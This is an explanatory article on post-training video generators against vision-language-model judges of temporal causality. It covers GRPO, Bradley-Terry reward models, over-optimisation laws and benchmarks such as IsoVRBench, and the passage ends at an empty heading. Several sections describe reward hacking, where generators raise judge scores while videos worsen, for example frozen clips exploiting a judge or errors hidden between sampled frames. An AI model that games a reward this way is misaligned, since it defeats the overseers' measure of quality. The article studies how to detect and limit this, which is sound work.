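# Training Video Generators on Learned Judges of Temporal Causality: How the Judges Can Be Gamed and How They Are Checked

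## How a video judge becomes a training reward

Video generators produce short clips from a text prompt, a starting image, or both. They learn most of their skill by imitating huge collections of real video. Developers then often train them a second time, using scores instead of real footage. Another model, the judge, rates each generated clip, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to make highly rated clips more likely. The judge is usually built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Many judges rate how good a clip looks and how well it matches its prompt. Some developers now also use judges to rate whether events happen in a possible order and whether effects follow visible causes. Such ratings may not stay reliable once a generator has trained on them, because the training reinforces anything that raises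 the score, including the judge's mistakes.

### The cup that moves too early

Suppose a generated clip shows a hand reaching for a cup, and the cup starts to slide a fifth of a second before the fingers touch it. The hand and cup then move together. Every frame is sharp and the cup's path has no jumps, but the clip is wrong because the cup's motion starts before its cause.

Temporal order is which event comes before which. In this clip, the slide comes before the touch. Smooth motion concerns the path of a single object. *MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it motion continuity, meaning a path free of sudden jumps and jitter. The cup's motion is continuous in this sense, but it fails the paper's test of physical plausibility, which is whether the motion fits the forces at work. Temporal causality is more specific. It requires each change to follow from a visible and physically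 possible cause that comes before it. The cup violates this requirement because nothing has caused it to move when it starts moving. A ball that falls too slowly after someone drops it is physically implausible, but it doesn't violate temporal causality, because the drop causes the fall and comes before it.

People can rate generated videos much higher for smoothness than for plausibility. Zhan and colleagues had three annotators rate each video on a five-point scale. On 166 difficult prompts, the generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 averaged 3.94 for continuity and only 2.37 for plausibility, while real footage averaged 4.92 and 4.81. In one of their failure cases, a volleyball bounces upward with nothing touching it.

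Sensitivity to temporal order is also different from sensitivity to causality, which *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with clips played backwards. A car cruising along a highway looks odd in reverse only because time runs the wrong way, while a reversed clip of a hammer shattering a vase also puts the effect before its cause. *YoCausal* tested whether each of 13 video generators assigned a lower likelihood to reversed footage than to the original, and whether the gap was wider on clips with a clear cause and effect. LTX-Video and Hunyuan-Video ranked high on the general test but low on the causal one. The generators' overall causal ranking correlated only weakly with their motion smoothness (Kendall's τ of 0.23, not statistically significant).

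In a chain of events, each step may look right even when the process as a whole is wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, simulated 50 scenes of colliding and toppling objects and gave nine generators the first frame and a description of the starting state. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between generated and simulated motion averaged 0.194 when only location counted and 0.043 when the motion also had to occur at the right time.

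The cup's fault is a type of what *From Priors to Perception* (2026) calls causal reversal, in which an outcome is shown before the action it depends on. Its examples include a cup that shatters on the floor before a person throws it and liquid that collects in a glass before the pouring starts. *Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of first-person videos of hands at work, scores each interaction through four gates in sequence: objects must persist, the interaction must begin with a valid cause, the contact must be plausible, and the scene must be stable afterwards. Scoring stops at the first failure, so the early-moving cup would pass the first gate, fail the second, and score one point out of four, however good the rest of the clip was.

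### From noise to a clip

Most current generators are diffusion or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The two differ mainly in what the network predicts at each step, which is the noise in classic diffusion and a velocity, or direction of travel, in flow matching. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design as three stages: an encoder compresses video into a smaller "latent" representation, a transformer learns to remove noise there, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

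In rectified flow, a common form of flow matching, training mixes a real clip's latent representation $x_0$ with pure noise $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the text prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$ with a squared-error loss. To make a new clip, the sampler starts with noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps (fifty is typical) against the predicted velocity until it reaches $t = 0$.

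In the standard design, the sampler denoises all the frames of a clip together, rather than finishing the frame with the touch and then working out what the cup does next. The loss has no term for causes preceding effects, so the generator has to learn that regularity from its data, as one pattern among many. Compression makes this harder because, as Li, Gu and colleagues point out, modern encoders compress video in time as well as in space, which makes fine temporal detail harder to learn in later training.

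### Two kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general VLM with instructions. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video judges, gives a typical recipe. GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-8B receives the text prompt and eight evenly spaced frames, and answers with one digit from 0 to 9. The score is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and rescaled to 0–100. The answer digit alone is too coarse, because on a sample of 200 pairs of clips, Qwen3-VL gave both clips the same digit about half the time.

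The rubric determines what the score measures. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) scores physical plausibility, the causal link between an interaction and the change it produces, and smooth flow separately. A change that looks spontaneous earns one point out of five for causality. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter prompt for robot videos, which requires the gripper to visibly touch the object during the frames in which the object moves. Being near the object does not count. *EgoForge* (2026), which trains a generator of first-person videos, instead uses a "temporal causality" reward that combines plausibility, coherence, causality and the absence of temporal artefacts in a single number. A video in which a cup slides early but smoothly could therefore still receive much of the credit.

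The alternative is a reward model, a judge trained for scoring. The standard example is VideoReward, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators and formed 182,000 pairs of clips. Professional annotators rated each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, choosing the better clip or a tie each time. The researchers then trained a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, to output three scores that agree with those choices.

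The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It treats the probability that people prefer clip $A$ to clip $B$ as a function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x^w, y) - r(x^l, y)\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $x^w$ the clip that people preferred and $x^l$ the other one. Equal scores imply a 50% chance for each clip and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred clip leads by two points, the model implies an 88% chance and the loss drops to 0.13. Only differences matter here, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning such as "causally correct".

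VideoReward uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The probability that $A$ wins becomes $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B})$, with $\theta = 5$. The probability that $B$ wins has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Two clips with equal scores then have a two-thirds chance of a tie and a one-sixth chance of a win each, which teaches the model to give indistinguishable clips similar scores. The annotators had also rated every clip from 1 to 5, which allowed a direct test of whether training on comparisons works better than training on ratings. A model trained to reproduce the ratings agreed with people on 65.6% of motion-quality pairs, excluding ties, while one trained on comparisons with the plain Bradley-Terry loss agreed on 73.5%.

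Three further details of VideoReward matter for causality:

- It samples two frames per second. Its training clips last three to six seconds, so it works from roughly 6 to 12 frames.
- It reads off the visual and motion scores at a point in the input before the prompt appears, so the wording of the prompt cannot influence them. The text-alignment score comes after the prompt.
- Its instructions for motion quality list stability, naturalness, aesthetic quality, blending with the background, clarity and amplitude. The nearest any of these comes to cause and effect is naturalness, which covers physical laws.

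The cup that moves early can therefore lower only part of one of the three scores. The finished model agreed with people on 74.7% of decided motion pairs, but on only 60.8% of the IsoVRBench pairs in which one clip was a copy of the other with its segments reordered.

The line between the two kinds of judge has blurred. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoScore2*, trained a VLM on 27,168 rated videos to write out an analysis and then give scores from 1 to 5. On 500 held-out videos it matched the human score for physical and common-sense consistency exactly 39% of the time. General VLMs with the same instructions, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 20 to 24%. (The test videos come from the same annotation effort as the training set, so VideoScore2 had something of a home advantage.)

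### One training iteration

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that began with language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the line of work that has carried it over to images, video and other media since mid-2025. One iteration goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and generate a group of $G$ complete clips, called rollouts. An ordinary flow-matching sampler follows a fixed path from its starting noise, which leaves nothing to explore along the way. GRPO for generators therefore adds a little fresh noise at each step (in mathematical terms, it replaces an ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one). Each step becomes a random draw with a known probability, and training can raise or lower that probability.
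2. Decode the rollouts, sample frames from each, and have the judge score them. This gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Normalise within the group. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

4. Update the generator so that rollouts with positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. For each rollout the algorithm maximises $\min\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$, where $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under a reference version. The clipping removes the incentive to move far in a single update.

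Suppose four rollouts of the cup prompt score 70, 62, 58 and 50. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 7.2, so the advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. If the cup slides early in the clip that scored 70, and that clip scored highest perhaps because it has the best lighting, the update makes both the early slide and the lighting more likely.

If the scores were instead 61, 60.2, 59.8 and 59, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread. A judge that barely separates the clips, and does so for bad reasons, therefore still produces a full-strength update. If the judge gives every clip the same score, the generator learns nothing from that prompt, which is another reason to avoid scoring in coarse digits.

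In the basic method, one final score applies equally to every denoising step of a rollout. The score also does not indicate when in the clip something went wrong.

Other methods use the same judges differently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on ready-made pairs of clips, improving its fit to the preferred clip relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Direct reward gradient methods treat the judge as a differentiable function and backpropagate its score through the video decoder to update the generator's weights. When the judge is a VLM, fitting this into GPU memory takes special engineering. Best-of-n selection generates n clips and keeps the highest-scoring one, as He and colleagues did with n = 5, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

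### When a higher score stops meaning a better video

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without improving, or even while worsening, what the score was meant to measure. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher score still goes with a better video. Researchers have tried to predict that point with over-optimisation laws. Random sampling produces some clips that the judge overrates, and the training update makes similar clips more common, so neither problem requires anything like intent in the generator.

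In an early case from the VideoReward experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a generator with DPO on pairs that VideoReward had labelled using the plain average of its three scores, so gains on two scores could offset a loss on the third. In one version, the constraint that kept the generator close to the original model was weaker at high noise levels. On one prompt set, VideoReward scored this version's clips above the original's 91% of the time for motion quality and 88% for visual quality, but only 28% of the time for text alignment. The generator's total on VBench, a separate benchmark outside the reward, fell from 83.2 to 80.9. A version that kept the constraint constant avoided these losses, beating the original 68% of the time for text alignment and scoring 83.4 on VBench.

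The same researchers found that too much DPO training badly damaged video quality even while some scores improved. They also warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores to videos that people find markedly worse, and they attribute this to the reward being differentiable, which makes it easy to manipulate. Differentiability may well be part of the cause, but GRPO and best-of-n selection also favour videos the judge overrates, and they never use its gradient. A judge whose gradient was unavailable could therefore still be hacked.

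### What a handful of frames leaves out

Some errors fall between the frames the judge sees. In the earlier cup example, the cup starts to slide at 2.1 seconds, but the fingers don't reach it until 2.3. A judge that samples two frames per second sees a still cup and an approaching hand at 2.0 seconds, then the hand on the slightly displaced cup at 2.5. A correct clip could produce the same two frames, so from these frames alone, no judge could reliably tell the two clips apart.

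If an error lasts 0.2 seconds and the sampled frames are 0.5 seconds apart, a frame falls inside the error 40% of the time. With eight frames spread evenly over a five-second clip, the figure is 32%. At 15 frames per second, the rate used in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, at least two frames always fall inside it. When no sampled frame shows the error, the faulty rollout is scored as if it were correct, so GRPO does not discourage the error.

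Several evaluation papers acknowledge the gap. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) lists transient errors among the things sparse frames can miss. The judge prompt in *VGI-Bench* (2026) forbids any claim about what happened between adjacent frames and accepts a violation only if a sampled frame visibly shows it. This rule is a sensible guard against invented errors, but a judge following it would not penalize the cup clip above.

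Sampling frames more densely would help, but it takes more computing time, and in GRPO the judge has to score every rollout. *Thinking with Frames* (2026) proposes scoring a first set of frames, then using the rest of a fixed budget on frames close to the ones that scored badly. This helps with a distortion that lingers in neighbouring frames. It would help less with the cup, because its neighbouring frames look fine.

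Giving judges more frames also has limited benefit. *PhyGround* (2026) ran three judges at one, two, four and eight frames per second and found only small changes in their overall bias, with no steady trend. It chose four but noted that any VLM judge can still miss fast events at that rate. The result doesn't show that sparse sampling is safe, because a rare error of a fifth of a second would barely affect an average over many videos. In the IsoVRBench tests, going from four frames to each judge's maximum raised accuracy by 4.4 points on stuttering clips and 1.5 points on reordered ones, averaged over eleven judges.

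*Physion-Eval* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 could separate realistic clips from unrealistic ones when given 12, 24 and then 48 frames per video. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, it scored 3.2%, 2.1% and 2.6% for third-person videos from the generator Kling 2.5. Many of the glitches in these videos were obvious to human viewers.

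## Theory: why agreement before training does not guarantee reliability after it

Developers measure a judge's agreement with people on clips from existing generators. Training then changes which clips the generator makes, and theory gives several reasons to expect the agreement to weaken. Most of these theoretical results concern abstract decision problems or language models, so they show what could go wrong with a video judge, but not how badly or how soon.

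### Unhackable judges

The strictest standard comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which the NeurIPS conference published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. It concerns policies, the reinforcement learning term for rules that choose actions, possibly at random. Here the policy is the generator. Write $J_{\text{judge}}(\pi)$ for the average judge score of clips from generator $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for their average true quality. The judge is hackable if there are two generators $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

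$$J_{\text{judge}}(\pi) < J_{\text{judge}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the judge is unhackable, and raising its average score can never lower average quality.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans three rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to video. Suppose a clip earns one point each for appearance, matching the prompt and causal order, and the judge checks only the first two. If there is only one prompt, and each generator always makes the same clip for it, this judge is unhackable. A clip might gain the appearance point and lose the causal-order point, but the true total stays the same. A judge that checks only appearance is hackable, because a clip could gain the appearance point and lose the other two, which lowers the true total.

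Real generators handle many prompts and sample at random, and either property is enough to make the two-point judge hackable too. For example, if training raises the share of clips with good appearance from 50% to 60% but lowers the share with correct causal order from 50% to 20%, the judge's average rises by 0.1 while the true average falls by 0.2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, the only unhackable judges are those that rank every policy exactly as true quality does and those that give every policy the same average score. Ranking individual clips correctly isn't enough. For example, a judge might score three clips 1, 0.3 and 0 when their true quality is 1, 0.6 and 0. A generator that always makes the middle clip has an average quality of 0.6 and an average score of 0.3. One that makes the best clip half the time and the worst clip otherwise averages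 0.5 on both, so it scores higher even though its average quality is lower. The theorem also holds when only generators that already score close to the maximum are considered.

The theorem shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not that training will go from one to the other or that the loss will be large. The researchers call their definition "arguably too strict". They also proved that finite sets of policies always allow some non-trivial unhackable proxy, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates with a corrected condition on the policies. Neither result clearly applies to a video generator, because its weights vary continuously but can reach only a small part of all possible distributions over clips. For infinite sets of this restricted kind, the original paper gives one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. The theory therefore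 offers no general guarantee for a video judge, but it doesn't prove that a particular one must fail either.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition that is closer to what a developer wants to know. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy correlates with true reward on a base policy's outputs, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For video, this would mean that the generator is worse after full training than before it. The definition sets no limit on how far the proxy and true reward can diverge on outputs that the base policy rarely or never produces.

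### Choosing the best of six clips

Suppose the judge's scores and the true quality of a generator's clips are jointly normal with correlation 0.7, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A clip with score $s$ then has an average true quality of $0.7s$. The highest of six independent normal draws averages 1.27, so picking the top-scoring of six rollouts gains

$$0.7 \times 1.27 \approx 0.89$$

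standard deviations of true quality. A perfect judge would gain 1.27. The difference arises because the winning clip is partly a good clip and partly a clip that the judge overrated.

Under these assumptions selection gives diminishing returns but never backfires. The best of 1,000 clips would gain 2.27 standard deviations.

Now suppose that one clip in 1,000 is almost motionless. A judge looking for effects that precede their causes finds none, and scores the clip 5 standard deviations above average. People who asked for an action rate it 2 below. This hardly affects the measured correlation, which falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and a test set of 300 clips would contain no frozen clip about three times out of four. But the results of selection change a great deal as the number of candidates grows:

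| Clips to choose from | Chance that at least one is frozen | Average true quality of the chosen clip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | +0.87 |
| 100 | 9.5% | +1.40 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.43 |

With six candidates the judge is still nearly as useful as before. With 1,000, a random pick would be better.

Training can exploit a judge's flaw further than selection from a fixed generator can, because training changes the generator. Each time GRPO samples a frozen clip, it reinforces it, so the updated generator produces such clips slightly more often in the next round. A flaw that began in one of every 1,000 clips could eventually appear in most of them. The average score would then approach +5 while average quality approached −2. The correlation of 0.7 was measured only on clips from the original generator, where the flaw was rare.

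The example combines two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation holds. The 0.38 lost in the best-of-six calculation is regressional, and the takeover by frozen clips is extremal.

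Large judging errors can also do damage even if the kind of clip doesn't change suddenly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect, but if very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For training, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with a penalty for moving away from that model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but a video judge would need its own measurement.

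### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and falls as a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

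They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the optimised model, and $x$ is an output sampled from $\pi$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models are identical and grows as $\pi$ produces more outputs that are rare under $\pi_{\text{init}}$. For best-of-n selection it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.96 for six candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. A generator that made only the frozen clips from the earlier example, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9.

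Two curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, for best-of-n selection on the left and reinforcement learning on the right. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly losses eat into them. Both depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and reaches zero about 2.7 times further out. (It has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.)

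Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, meaning they withstood more optimisation. A penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It halted training at a shorter distance but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

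They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to outputs that drift away from the proxy's training data. One remedy is to retrain the proxy on fresh labels as training proceeds. If a run of total length $d$ is split into $k$ equal stages, each with a new proxy, their formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same and distances add across stages. The loss from ordinary noise would remain.

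Later language-model studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for true quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge. In their model, the gain in true reward $\Delta$ satisfies

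$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across possible responses, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly: with $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons lifts it by only 37%. Their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They have yet to test the law with human preferences or by actually training a policy.

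These results do not establish that video generators follow the same curves. When a gold judge model stands in for human judgement, the experiment cannot reveal errors that people notice but both the gold judge and the proxy miss. This matters for causality because two judges that receive the same eight frames would both miss a premature movement that happens between those frames. The distance between generators is also harder to measure for video, because the probabilities that GRPO uses describe whole denoising paths, and two generators can differ more along those paths than in their finished clips.

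The training algorithm, as well as the judge, may cause video quality to decline. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) traces some over-optimisation in flow-matching generators to a bias in the probability ratio $\rho$ that stops GRPO's clipping from restraining overconfident updates. To show that the curves transfer, researchers would need to have people rate clips from checkpoints along a training run, and then predict the later ratings from a curve fitted to the earlier ones.

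### Small score gaps and full-sized updates

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, so a small judging error can have a large effect when the scores are close together. Four rollouts that score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as four that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Suppose the judge has scored the first clip 0.04 too low. In the tightly clustered group, its correct score is 0.74, the highest of the four. The error changes its advantage from +1.34 to −1.34, so training discourages the clip it should have reinforced most. In the widely spread group, correcting the score from 0.10 to 0.14 moves the advantage only from −1.34 to −1.21. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the smallest gap counts as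 much as the largest.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* by modeling each reward as true utility $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, so the variance of a group's scores is roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it accounts for 80% of the variance in the clustered group above and 0.8% in the spread one, yet GRPO gives both groups updates of the same size. When they removed the division by the group's standard deviation from a language model's training, the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

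Noise that is independent from clip to clip mainly slows learning, because it partly cancels over many prompts, but consistent errors do not cancel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, saw this in image generators. Images became unnaturally dark as one judge's scores rose, and training on another judge led to oversaturated colours. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage", in which near-identical scores turn into large advantages. They instead compare the images in each group in pairs and use each image's win rate as the reward. On their benchmark of how well images follow prompts, this scored 69.5, against 63.6 for the best of the ordinary judges.

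The reason for that gain is less clear. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising those gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again, so win rates don't shrink the update when the images are nearly equal. They help if the judge compares images more reliably than it scores them. The pairwise method also used a judge that the baselines did not, UnifiedReward-Think, so some of the improvement may come from a better judge.

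*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests other remedies, including skipping prompts whose images all score about the same and changing the division. These would limit how much a small error affects the generator, but a judge that consistently scores dark images higher would still push the generator towards them, only more slowly.

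### Three causes of failure

When the judge's scores rise but the videos get worse, the judge may have failed to measure a relevant property from the start, the generator may have begun producing videos unlike those in the judge's training data, or selection may have favoured videos whose scores were too high by chance. These causes need different remedies, and the score curve alone does not show which one is responsible.

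A judge may be unable to detect errors in causal timing, because the sampled frames don't show them or because its score barely depends on frame order. This can be tested before any training by editing an ordinary clip so that a cup slides a fifth of a second too early, with nothing else changed, and scoring both versions. If the scores match across many such pairs, the judge was insensitive to the fault from the beginning. If they differ once the judge receives more frames, the missing frames were the problem. Training on such a judge can make early slides more common if they accompany something it does reward, or if the generator sacrifices correct timing to get more of that reward.

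When the generator's clips shift away from the judge's training data, the judge passes the editing test and agrees with people at first, but agrees less and less on clips from later checkpoints, because it gives high scores to a kind of clip it rarely or never saw in training. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shift in a video generator. Fresh human labels on the new clips should restore the agreement if shift is the cause, but should do little if the judge's input never contained the relevant information.

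A drop in agreement between people and the judge doesn't by itself show that the judge has become less accurate. Training can make a generator's clips more alike, which makes them harder for both people and the judge to rank. Comparing clips from the trained generator with clips from the original avoids much of this problem. If people prefer the original clips but the judge scores the new ones higher, the judge has failed in a way that similarity can't explain.

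Scoring the winners with a second judge can reveal noise in the first judge's scores. In the best-of-six example, the first judge scores the chosen clips 1.27 standard deviations above average. An equally accurate judge with independent errors would score them only 0.62 above, while their true quality would be 0.89 above. So if noise is the only problem, the winners score lower with the second judge, but people still find them better than average. The second judge's errors have to be independent, because a deterministic judge given the same frames will repeat its own mistakes, and two judges trained on similar data may share them.

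## Controlled edits: can judges see the order of frames?

To test whether a judge notices a fault, researchers need pairs of clips that differ in one known way. In October 2026 Li and colleagues released 8,000 such pairs as IsoVRBench and tested nine video reward models and two general VLMs on them. When the two clips differed only in the order of their frames, people always chose the right one. The best reward model chose correctly 60.8% of the time at its usual settings, compared with 50% for guessing, and no judge exceeded 66.1% with any number of frames.

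### What ordinary preference pairs hide

Developers normally test judges on clips that different generators made from the same prompt. These clips differ in sharpness, content and motion at once. If a judge rates clip A above clip B, as people do, its score may reflect an impossible event in B or merely B's duller colours.

Asking annotators to rate one property at a time only partly solves this. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues had raters compare the visual quality of original clips with that of copies that had clumsier motion. Among raters who expressed a preference, the original won in 17 of 20 pairs of whole videos but in none of the 17 corresponding pairs of still frames. The clumsier motion had apparently lowered their opinion of the visual quality.

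The generator's identity is an especially strong cue. On *VideoGen-RewardBench*, a benchmark of about 26,500 labelled pairs, clips from Kling 1.5 win 80.9% of their comparisons and clips from EasyAnimate v4 win only 16.8%. Li and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the names of the two generators, not the videos, and picks the generator that won more often against the other in the rest of the data. They tested it on VideoGen-RewardBench, on a second preference benchmark, GenAI-Bench, and on human labels from *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) for clips from four generators.

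| Benchmark | Generators | Accuracy from generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 labels | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The table doesn't prove that judges take this shortcut, because better generators do make better videos, and a judge that looked only at quality would often favour the same clips. But there is some evidence that VideoReward does carry over a ranking of generators from its training data. On the VBench-2.0 clips, it favoured the two generators in its training data more than people did, and the other two less. Sora, which was not in the training data, won 61.9% of its comparisons according to people and 47.9% according to VideoReward. With only four generators, this pattern would turn up by chance one time in eight.

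The same cue exists outside video generation. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited a benchmark of preferences between written descriptions of emotions. A probe given only the identity of the model that wrote each description scored 65.5, while two fine-tuned judges scored 66.5 and 66.8.

### One change at a time

Li and colleagues start from an 81-frame clip, about five seconds long, from the generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. They edit it to make a second clip that is worse in a known respect, so nobody has to label which clip is better. They want each edit to be noticeable to people, to leave other properties unchanged, and to produce a clip that still resembles something a generator might make.

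Temporal Shuffle cuts the clip into six segments of about 0.8 seconds and reorders them so that none stays in its original place, keeping every frame. Shuffling a clip with little motion would hardly change it, so the researchers used the 1,000 original clips with the most motion. Frame Hold keeps only 8 to 12 frames and repeats each one until the next is due. Events stay in the right order, but the picture changes only about every half second, so motion looks jerky.

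The other six edits involve new rendering. Three swap in a weaker generator, which can change everything at once. The researchers included these three because they resemble ordinary preference pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which people or judges preferred the original clip. For the judges, this share is out of 1,000 pairs per edit.

| Edit | What is different in the second clip | People | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 |
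|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments in a new order | 100% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames, each repeated | 93% | 71.6% | 64.7% |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between 8 or 12 original frames | 100% | 84.7% | 57.5% |
| Attribute Edit | One attribute of the prompt | 98% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| Reduced Steps | 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 84% | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | Smaller generator, same first frame | 98% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
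| Weak Gen (5B) | Smaller generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 98% | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Smallest generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B | 100% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

The human figures come from 45 pairs per edit. Raters saw the two clips in random order, judged visual quality, motion and text alignment separately, and could call a tie. The researchers also included 64 pairs of identical clips, and the raters called every one a tie. With only 45 pairs, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 92%, which is still far above 60.8%.

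Motion Re-gen is a less controlled edit than the two that reuse the original frames, because it may also change how individual frames look. Raters who compared single frames from 45 pairs called 41 of the pairs equal. But PickScore, a reward model that scores each frame separately and so cannot measure motion, scored the original clip higher 68.3% of the time. The regenerated stretches used 30 denoising steps instead of 50, which may have left slight visual differences that affect PickScore's scores.

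### Why the judges fail on shuffled clips

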